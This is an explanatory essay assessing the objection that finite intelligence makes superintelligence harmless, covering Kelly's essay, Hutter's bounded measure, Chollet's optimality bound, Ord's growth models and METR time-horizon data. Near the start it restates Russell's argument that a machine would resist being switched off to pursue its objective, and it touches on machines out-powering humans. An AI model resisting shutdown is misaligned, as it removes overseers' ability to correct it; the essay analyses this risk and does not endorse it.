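# The objection that intelligence cannot be infinite, so superintelligence is no threat

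## The argument and where it comes from

Some sceptics about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that nothing physical is infinite, that intelligence is physical, and that fears of superintelligent machines are therefore overblown.

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The wording comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with people and does not mention infinity. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the process an "intelligence explosion",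 which now means a rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a common reason for fearing superintelligent machines. He argues that people cannot foresee all the harm such a machine might do in pursuit of a badly chosen objective, and that the machine would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. An intelligence explosion would add to the danger by leaving very little time to solve the problem of control.

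### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the sceptics' argument has five steps:

1. The fear of superintelligence assumes that machine intelligence can grow without limit.
2. No physical quantity is infinite.
3. Intelligence is a physical quantity.
4. Intelligence therefore has a limit.
5. The fear is therefore overblown.

A quantity can be finite at every moment and still have no maximum. Something that doubles every year, for example, is never infinite but eventually passes any given number. So to get from "no physical quantity is infinite" to "intelligence has a limit", the sceptic needs the stronger premise that every physical quantity has a highest possible value, as speed does. A sceptic can reasonably defend that premise.

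The argument's opening step is that fear of superintelligence depends on intelligence being unlimited. Without that step, a limit on intelligence would not show that the fear is misplaced. So it matters whether the people who worry about superintelligence assume that intelligence is unlimited.

The association with infinity comes partly from the mathematics of growth. Researchers who model an intelligence explosion often let A stand for the capability of AI systems and suppose that it grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r equals 1, growth is exponential and A stays finite at every date. If r is greater than 1, A passes every finite value before a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t). It equals 10 at t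 = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses the same function to explain that the "technological singularity" futurists speak of, the moment at which machine intelligence begins to run away from ours, is not a mathematical singularity. Many who expect it argue only for exponential growth. Modellers who do use equations with a vertical asymptote typically expect them to stop fitting the facts before capability becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes" that capability will really reach infinity.

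Other recent work starts from the premise that intelligence has limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a theoretical model of the best possible machine reasoner to set an upper bound on superintelligence. It also lists physical constraints on any real system, including the speed of light and the energy needed to erase information.

The sceptics have some basis for associating superintelligence with infinite intelligence. Ord observes that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that the process would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational. Russell writes that a machine's acquisition of computing power, algorithms and knowledge "will continue without limit", a remark about resources that is easy to misread as a claim about intelligence. The argument's first step fairly describes some loose talk, but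 not the technical literature or Good's definition.

### Two versions of the argument

The simplest version of the argument is that intelligence cannot be infinite, so there is little to fear from superintelligence. This assumes that the fear is of unlimited intelligence. Without that assumption, the argument proves only that intelligence has some maximum, which could be at any level.

A fuller version of the objection adds that the limit on intelligence may be close to the human level. The ceiling is the highest level of ability that anything can reach, in one task or overall, and the headroom is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. The fuller version concludes that there may be little headroom for a machine to use.

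This version works whatever anyone believes about infinity. If the best possible mind were only slightly better than the best human one, no machine could far surpass people, and a superintelligence in Good's sense could not exist. An intelligence explosion might begin, but it would soon reach the limit. However, this version requires more evidence. If the limit may be close to the human level, then superintelligence may be impossible. To show that the fear is overblown, the sceptic also needs some reason to think that such a close limit is likely.

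### Kelly's essay

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known statement of the fuller version. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, addresses the question audiences ask him most often, whether AI systems will become so much smarter than people that humans go extinct. The essay first appeared in the online publication Backchannel and readers shared it widely, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, a notice from the foundation Kelly helped establish. The *Wired* text is dated 25 April 2017. The essay is better known by its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which is also its title on Kelly's website, The Technium.

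Kelly identifies five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon and take over. He argues that no evidence so far supports any of them, and he answers with five claims of his own, which he calls heresies.

| | Assumption Kelly attacks | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
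| 2 | Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AI will not either |
| 3 | Silicon can support human intelligence | Cost will constrain attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

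Kelly's fourth point is the argument from finiteness. He says that believers in superhuman AI, especially those who expect it to keep improving itself, hold an "essential belief that intelligence has an infinite scale". He finds no evidence for that belief. He writes that no other physical dimension is infinite, as far as scientists know. His examples are temperature, which has a lower and an upper limit, and space, time and speed, which are finite. The number line may be infinite, but it is not physical. Kelly concludes that reason is probably finite too.

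Kelly goes beyond this bare version and asks where the limit is. People tend to believe that it is far above them, as they are above an ant, and he questions what supports that belief. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he asks, adding that the limits might also be only a short distance away. He raises both possibilities as questions and does not claim that either is true. The questions shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who predicts a machine far more intelligent than us must give some evidence that the limit is high enough to allow one.

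Kelly then qualifies this by arguing that although each dimension of thought has its own limit, there may be hundreds of dimensions, and so a vast variety of possible minds. He lists about two dozen that might be superior to ours in some way, including a human-like mind that answers faster, a mind that never forgets anything, and a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. The last example is Good's chain of improving machines, and it fits awkwardly with the suggestion that people may already be at the maximum.

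Kelly's fourth point also concerns the pace of progress. He takes exponential growth to mean that the power of AI doubles at some regular interval, and in 2017 he saw no sign of this. Only the resources that people devote to AI were growing that way. When he raised this with Ray Kurzweil, a prominent forecaster of the singularity, Kurzweil answered that AI rises by levels and that each added level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly considered this nearly the opposite of an explosion, since exponentially growing effort was producing only a steady rise. He therefore expects an "explosion" only in the sense of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms in the fossil record. He thinks many new kinds of mind will appear, unlike ours but not necessarily superior to it.

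This part of the essay has held up less well than the question about the limit. Ord reports that the length of the professional computer tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. He also shows that how fast progress appears depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history looks exponential if one plots the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This doesn't settle where the ceiling is, because a quantity can grow exponentially for a long time and then level off.

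Kelly is more cautious than his title suggests. He writes that he could be wrong, and that researchers might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence or find that intelligence is "infinite in all directions". He thinks some kind of AI singularity is highly unlikely but puts its probability above zero. He calls superhuman AI a remote possible threat to human existence that is worth considering, and he agrees with those who want to engineer friendly AI and give it values that match ours. He compares the threat to an asteroid strike, saying that people should support the groups that watch for asteroids but should not let asteroids govern city planning or climate policy. His conclusion is about how much weight the danger deserves, and it is milder than the claim that superintelligence is no threat.

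Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy soon published a reply, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, which argues that even if Kelly's five counter-claims are true, superintelligence could still exist, because it would only have to outperform humans.

### Related arguments

Several writers have used limits of this kind against the narrower idea of runaway growth. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey doubts that intelligence can "run away at all" and points to the limit on the speed of objects through space. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* relies on the maxim that nothing grows exponentially for ever. It rates the chance of reaching superintelligence through a self-improving loop as very low, but accepts that AI carries other dangers, such as help with engineering pathogens.

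Walsh gives the most careful treatment. He writes that any thinking machine will be subject to physical law, and that intelligence may have further limits that emerge from its own complexity. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near such a limit, or that the limit must be far beyond us. In the same article he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubts that its intelligence will then increase exponentially.

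The objection that intelligence cannot be infinite is a minor part of the wider debate. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts sceptics' arguments into six groups and does not list this one separately. The closest arguments he lists are that superintelligence is impossible and that self-improvement is impossible, both of which he classes as technical objections.

### Who said what in Russell's chapter

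Readers who know the argument through Russell may take it for Kelly's, because the two appear within two pages of each other, but Russell does not connect them. Chapter 6 of *Human Compatible* surveys objections to worrying about AI, and on pages 146 and 147 it includes a short list headed "Instantly regrettable remarks". Russell attributes the remarks to "well-known AI researchers" but declines to name them because, he says, a perceived threat to one's life's work can lead a thoughtful person to say things they might later wish to retract. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* takes the heading to imply that the researchers should have been embarrassed.

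The list has five entries. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and another is that horses are stronger than people, yet nobody demands proof that they are safe. The fourth is the bare version of the argument from finiteness, stated in a single sentence. Russell's refutation, also one sentence, is that a superintelligence need not be infinite to cause trouble and that physics allows computers far more powerful than the brain.

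Russell repeats the sentence in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article he drew from the chapter, and again does not name who said it. He adds that he chose his examples from dozens he had read in articles or heard at conferences. He gives no reference in either place, so a reader cannot check whether the researchers said anything more in the argument's defence.

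Russell introduces Kelly on page 148 of the book, under a different heading and for a different claim, namely that intelligence has no single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He calls Kelly a "remarkably perceptive technology commentator" but quotes nothing from Kelly's fourth point. The chapter therefore responds to the bare version of the objection but not to Kelly's question about how close the limit might be.

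## The case that intelligence has a limit and that people may be near it

The fuller version of the sceptics' argument requires both that intelligence has a highest possible level and that people are already close to it. Sceptics usually base the first claim on the premise that nothing physical is infinite.

### Is nothing physical infinite?

Nobody knows whether this premise is true. Kelly counts space among the finite things, but astronomers have established only that the part of the universe they can see is finite. Light from farther away has not had time to reach us. Astronomers' measurements fit either an infinite universe or a finite but very large one.

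Temperature, another of Kelly's examples, raises a different difficulty because it can be infinite in some systems. In some crystals, the atomic nuclei behave like small magnets, which physicists call spins. In the simplest case, each spin in a magnetic field has two possible states, low-energy and high-energy. At temperature T, the number of high-energy spins divided by the number of low-energy spins is e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy gap between the states and k is a constant. As the spins gain energy, this ratio rises towards 1. When it equals 1, E/kT is zero, so T is infinite. If the spins gain a little more energy, most of them are in the high-energy state and T becomes negative.

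In 1951, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced spins with a negative temperature in a crystal of lithium fluoride. They then watched the spins lose energy and return to an ordinary temperature by way of an infinite one, though the crystal's energy was finite throughout. On a scale that uses 1/T instead of T, this same change passes through zero.

Whether a quantity "can be infinite" depends partly on how one measures it. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, but relativity sets no upper limit on the energy of a moving particle. A proton that goes from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light gains less than 1% in speed, while its energy of motion becomes about 3.5 times as large.

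Sceptics can give up the general premise without losing much, because a machine with finite matter and energy can carry out only a finite number of operations in a given time. But to get from there to a limit on intelligence, they need a way to measure intelligence, and not everyone accepts that one exists. Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If Brock is right, the sceptics' third step fails, because it treats intelligence as a physical quantity. It would then make little sense to ask whether people are near the limit.

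### A measure of intelligence with a maximum

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that does have a maximum. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, task or world in which an agent acts, observes the results and receives rewards. The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected success in each environment, from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. The factor 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight. Since these weights add to no more than 1, no agent can score above 1.

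Hutter (2012) uses this measure in *Can Intelligence Explode?* to ask whether intelligence has a limit. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which is theoretical. At each step AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can work out how every possible program behaves. Real machines can approach its score but never reach it. Hutter accepts that, at face value, such a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

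He illustrates the idea with two games. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, a player who never lost would have the highest possible intelligence, and a faster computer would add nothing. Checkers is a harder example, as Yampolskiy points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Researchers solved the game in 2007, and no player can improve on their solution.

Chess also has a perfect strategy: search every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best move, assuming the opponent will do the same. No practical computer could finish that search. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. So skill at chess has a limit, but programs can keep improving without reaching it.

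The maximum of 1 comes partly from how Legg and Hutter built their scale. They cap success in each environment at 1 and then take a weighted sum, so the total must have a limit. Perfect play in a game is a real limit on any scale, but we can't tell from the existence of a top score how much more an agent with that score could do than a person could.

### What happens when the scale changes

Hutter shows that whether intelligence appears to explode can depend on the scale used to measure it. He imagines a chess program whose intelligence I equals t at time t, so it rises steadily towards the perfect score of 1 without an explosion. He then measures the same program by 1/(1 − I), which is one divided by its distance from perfection, and this measure grows without limit as I approaches 1.

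| Score I | Distance from perfection, 1 − I | Rescaled score, 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no finite value |

A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000, and the rescaled score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Rescaling doesn't change how well the program plays chess. Hutter prefers the original scale because he thinks a program that gains 0.001 has become only a tiny bit more intelligent. He concludes that the rescaled score has a mathematical singularity, but probably without a real intelligence explosion.

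The rescaled score is more useful for some purposes. If 0.99 and 0.999 are the chances that two machines get any one step of a long task right, the first machine makes an error about once in 100 steps and the second about once in 1,000, which are the rescaled figures. On a 100-step task, the first machine has a 37% chance of finishing without an error and the second 90%. Hutter's measure is an average over environments, not a success rate per step, so this example does not refute his preference, but it does show that a small gain near the top of a scale can make a large practical difference.

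Hutter similarly writes that in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny lead might determine which of them survived or held power. He compares this to sports in which a split second decides the winner, but admits that the analogy is weak. If he is right about the tiny lead, a ceiling just above human level would not be enough to make superior machines harmless. Agents at the ceiling could also differ in speed and in the information available to them.

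Hutter is less sure that the chess example applies to the real world, which is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit. Intelligence might then have no upper bound. He says that these arguments are hard to make rigorous.

He also gives the sceptics a reason to think that people are high on the scale. Observers have often called human behaviour irrational until they understood the person's goal, so people may already be close to the best possible at achieving their goals. Hutter writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." One reason for his doubt is that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. He sees no good argument that this series stops near us, even among biological minds.

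### Is the limit close?

Walsh finds little reason to place the limit either near people or far above them. He expects the physical limits to be much higher for electronic or quantum machines than for brains. His example of a limit that emerges from complexity is Dunbar's number, which implies that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. The number comes from Dunbar's data showing that primates with larger brains tend to live in larger social groups. But this suggests a limit that rises with brain size, so the example gives little support to the idea of a fixed limit just above people.

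Walsh also warns that an AI system might improve itself forever without ever becoming much more intelligent. If each generation gains half as much as the one before, the system never does better than double its original intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains do not always add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes any number, although it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

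Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh that limits exist, but answers that they may be too far away for any machine to reach in practice, in which case they would have no observable effect. He also speculates that the constants of physics might change over time, but his reply does not depend on this. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy estimates where the limit is.

### Chollet's optimality bound

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a reasoning test, makes a more definite case in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. Morning Coffee's blog post in reply, *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), takes the essay's core argument to be that our environment puts a hard limit on individual intelligence. A brain needs a body, tools and a culture to be of much use, and Chollet holds that most human intelligence is in our civilisation. He concludes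 that intelligence will go on expanding at a roughly linear pace, as brains and their surroundings develop together.

*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) uses the gap between people and chimpanzees to argue that large differences in cognitive ability go with large differences in the power to shape the environment. This is a good answer to the idea that surroundings set the limit, because people built most of the surroundings in which they now think. It does not refute Chollet's claim that building those surroundings takes time.

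Chollet later made a different argument, in a post that the blogger Alex Towell quotes and answers in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet says that people wrongly picture intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height, and talk of future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He argues that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, any further improvement is marginal.

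The ratio measures how efficiently a learner turns experience into models that work in new situations. A learner that needs three examples to grasp a rule has a better ratio than one that needs a thousand. Every learner needs some evidence, so a best possible ratio is plausible. Towell identifies this best ratio with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weights every computable explanation of the evidence by its simplicity. AIXI uses essentially the same method to predict its environment.

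Chollet is right that an IQ of 10,000 means nothing, because an IQ score ranks a person among other people. Even a score of 300 would mean a person was smarter than all but about one person in 10^40, according to the forum comment *it’s not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ*. The same comment suggests that biology limits human intelligence, since a skull holds only so much brain, the body can supply it with only so much energy, and neurons pass signals at a limited speed. A computer in a warehouse is not subject to these limits.

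According to Towell, Chollet also claims that people are already close to the best possible ratio. As evidence, Towell cites scores on ARC, whose puzzles require a person or machine to infer a rule from a few examples. He writes that people score about 85% and that AI systems score much lower despite having far more data and computing power. This comparison is out of date. By the spring of 2026 AI systems had beaten the first two versions of the test, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 161 Part 1* notes. Chollet could fairly answer that these systems learned from far more data than any person does, so a high score does not prove that they learn efficiently. Even so, the old scores showed at most that people learned more efficiently than the machines of the time, not how far people were from the best possible learner.

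Towell accepts that people are close to the bound on this kind of efficiency, but denies that this makes them nearly optimal in general. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats every other on all possible problems. Evolution fitted the human mind to the problems our ancestors faced, so the mind may perform badly on others. The theorem supports less than Towell wants, because it gives all possible problems equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and with that weighting a best agent exists. But Towell is right that "nearly optimal" has to mean nearly optimal for a particular range of problems.

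Towell's second objection concerns memory. Chollet treats speed, working memory and recall as separate from intelligence, and says that people can mostly get these advantages from outside tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once and may not see a pattern that involves all 500 together. His example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Chollet's side can point out that people built AlphaFold, so it is one of the outside tools he has in mind. Towell answers that people can check AlphaFold's predictions but cannot follow how it reaches them, and that they could not steer a more general system they had built.

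Chollet's definition also limits what his argument can prove about superintelligence. Even if people are close to the best possible conversion ratio, a machine with the same ratio but far more speed and memory could still far surpass them at intellectual work, which would make it a superintelligence in Good's sense. To rule this out, Chollet would have to show that the extra speed and memory add little, or that people with good tools can always keep up.

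### Limits that apply to every reasoner

Some limits follow from mathematics or physics and apply to any mind, however intelligent. The essayist Reginald Raye collects many of them in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, and credits a fifth of the argument to the AI model Claude Opus 5. He concludes that omniscience is impossible but grants that intelligence could far exceed the human level.

Many planning and scheduling problems are hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially. If a plan involves yes-or-no choices that all affect one another, each new choice doubles the number of possible plans. If a planner has to try them all, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all problems of this kind quickly, but nobody has settled this question, which is known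 as P versus NP.

If they are right, no machine will find the best answer to every large planning problem, though machines may still find very good ones. Walsh acknowledges that the theory is mostly about worst cases, and that AI systems usually rely on heuristics, shortcuts that work well in practice. He adds that for some problems even a good approximation is out of reach. Yampolskiy suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of these difficulties, but this is too hopeful, since no known quantum method solves the hardest search problems quickly. Chess is better evidence that intractable search does not hold machines to the human level, because programs beat every human player even though perfect play is out of reach.

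Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no computer program can solve every case. Rice's theorem, for instance, rules out a general method for determining what any given program will do. Raye infers that superintelligent machines could not, in general, be transparent to one another or to themselves. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, especially those designed with such proofs in mind. Yampolskiy adds that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since people cannot solve them either.

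Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict systems such as the weather, because a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. An initial error e that grows at rate λ reaches an unacceptable size D after a time of (1/λ) × ln(D/e). If errors double every day, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days, and quantum physics limits how precise measurements can become. So no machine will predict the weather on a given afternoon decades ahead.

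A machine could still make better use of existing measurements, and it could forecast averages, as climate scientists do. It could also influence a chaotic system without a long forecast by making frequent small corrections, as a pilot does in turbulent air without predicting every gust.

A lack of data also limits what a reasoner can work out. Most traces of the past have disappeared, and no amount of intelligence can recover a fact that left no evidence. Plentiful data can also leave a question open. If two things tend to occur together, observation alone may not reveal whether one causes the other or a third thing causes both. Raye concludes that even a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has collected would eventually have to go out and run an experiment.

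This counts against the idea of a machine that works out everything by thought alone. A machine could still design better experiments than people do, or learn more from each result. But some experiments, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, take a fixed amount of time whoever designs them. An intelligence explosion would therefore face delays in medicine that it would not face in mathematics, where a machine can check a proof by calculation.

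## The reply that a machine need only surpass people

In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers the bare version of the argument by saying that "superintelligence doesn't need to be infinite to be problematic". He also makes a claim about how powerful physics allows computers to be, but his answer doesn't depend on it.

Even if intelligence cannot be infinite, it does not follow that machines cannot surpass people. No car can reach an infinite speed, but a car can kill a pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour. To show that cars are harmless, someone would have to show that their top speed is lower than the speed at which a collision kills. Likewise, the sceptics would have to show that the ceiling on machine ability is lower than the level at which a machine becomes dangerous. Their premises, if true, show only that the ceiling is finite.

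The same reasoning would dismiss dangers that nobody doubts. No epidemic can infect infinitely many people, and no flood contains an infinite amount of water. Human intelligence is finite too, yet people have driven many other species to extinction.

### Comparing minds that differ in many ways

A sceptic can reply that "above us" has no meaning. This is Kelly's first counter-claim. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so no machine can simply be smarter than a person. Russell accepts most of the premise. He agrees that nobody can rank all people in a strict order of intelligence, since one person may reason better about space and another about social life. He also thinks it makes no sense to call Google's search engine more or less intelligent than AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, because they have almost nothing in common.

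Russell denies that this removes the worry. Chimpanzees, he writes, probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. If that advantage made "smarter" meaningless, we could not call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it". The argument would work equally well with any other mental task at which chimpanzees do better. One species can control whether another survives without being ahead in every mental ability, though we cannot tell from this example which human abilities made the difference.

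The reply to Kelly from Princeton CITP uses baseball instead. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, so the professionals are better players even though the job has many dimensions. The comparison becomes unclear only when each side is ahead in something. A reader objects in a comment that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, while nobody understands the components of intelligence as well. That makes it hard to establish that a machine leads in every dimension, but such a lead would still be meaningful. The post's author expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

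Kelly separately argues that no machine can lead in everything, because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. The writer Erik Hoel has developed this idea further. A blog post in reply to both, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that no mind can be the best at everything but denies that this protects people. To be dangerous, a machine would need to surpass people only in the skills that help it predict and influence the world. It would not need much of what a brain evolved to do, such as keeping a body alive and staying popular in a group.

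The post adds that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, which we would not expect if every gain in one ability weakened another. This evidence is suggestive at best, because severe trade-offs might appear only in minds much closer to the limit.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more developed case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To turn that into one score, someone has to sort all possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts, as Legg and Hutter do when they give simple environments more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider every such choice arbitrary. They argue that for any model that gives a machine one score, there is another, about as plausible, that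 gives it a very different score.

They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. If they are right, a machine is unlikely to outperform people at virtually all intellectual work, which is a reason to doubt that superintelligence, as Good defined it, will arrive.

But their view also takes away a warning sign. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, cautions that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. For example, a machine could far exceed every expert at breaking into computer networks yet fail at tasks that children find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that such failures do not prove that a machine lacks great ability, just as optical illusions do not prove that people are unintelligent. Without a single scale, we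 have to compare C with D for each dangerous ability separately, and a machine could reach a dangerous level in one of them long before it surpassed people in general.

### Explosive growth with a finite end

An intelligence explosion does not require infinite intelligence either. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, if the exponent r is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on units of time. These times add up to 1, so A has no finite value at t = 1.

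Ord argues that real AI development is unlikely to behave this way, because progress comes in steps. An AI system helps build its successor, which takes time to design and train before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so capability stays finite however much each round adds.

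Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite every year. If it instead grew continuously at a rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity after one year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades.

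Kurzweil, one of the best-known forecasters of the singularity, thought a mathematical singularity, where growth reaches infinity in finite time, was unlikely. Ord quotes him as doubting that a finite world could produce "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing". Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log(A), which gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. He accepted something close to the sceptics' premise and still expected machines to far surpass people.

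Ord expects growth to level off eventually, and he describes several possible limits. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge. Growth might stop sooner because of the matter and energy available, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or gaps in the training data. Some weakness in the system that began the process might stop it even earlier. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of the best possible mind.

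The logistic equation is a simple model of growth with a ceiling:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term is negligible and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. The table shows a capability that starts at 1 and would double every year if it had no ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
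| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

At year 5 the two curves differ by only about 3%, so someone measuring progress then would struggle to tell whether there was a ceiling. The limited curve climbs fastest just before year 10, as it passes 500.

If the best human performance on this scale is 10, both curves pass it after about 3.3 years, and the limited one levels off at almost 100 times the human level. If the ceiling were 12 instead of 1,000, the machine would pass people after about 5.8 years and never lead them by more than 20%. Only the lower of these two finite ceilings is at all reassuring, because it is close to the human level.

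Ord combines the minimum generation time and the ceiling to sketch how an explosion might unfold. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over the work, the generation time shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but faster than when people did the research. Finally, it slows and levels off.

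The danger could come long before that plateau. Ord notes that even a simple tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress each year. Safety researchers and governments might not be able to keep up.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Kelly wrote in 2017 that he saw no sign of exponential growth in what AI could do. The measure that people now cite most often against him came later, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a curve to each AI system's results. The system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

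The time horizon of the leading systems has doubled about every four months, a rate of eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Kelly's observation therefore no longer holds for this measure.

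The rate of doubling seems fairly secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

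Exponential growth in this measure is harder to interpret. Ord's warning about chess ratings applies here too, because the apparent pace of progress depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem of this kind in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

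Ord also points out that a time horizon could become infinite without anything in the machine being infinite. A system that never failed at the kind of task METR uses, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and other systems might solve harder problems with less computing power.

The November results were also uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than on work that calls for judgement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict this kind of profile. Exponential growth in one group of abilities does not show that the others will follow.

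### From a lead to a threat

Russell's reply shows that safety does not follow from intelligence being finite, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. Slate Star Codex observes that Russell defends a much weaker claim than the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell argues that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this may be worth worrying about. He does not assume a very fast takeoff. The machine's lead might still be small, give it little power, or serve goals that do not conflict with ours.

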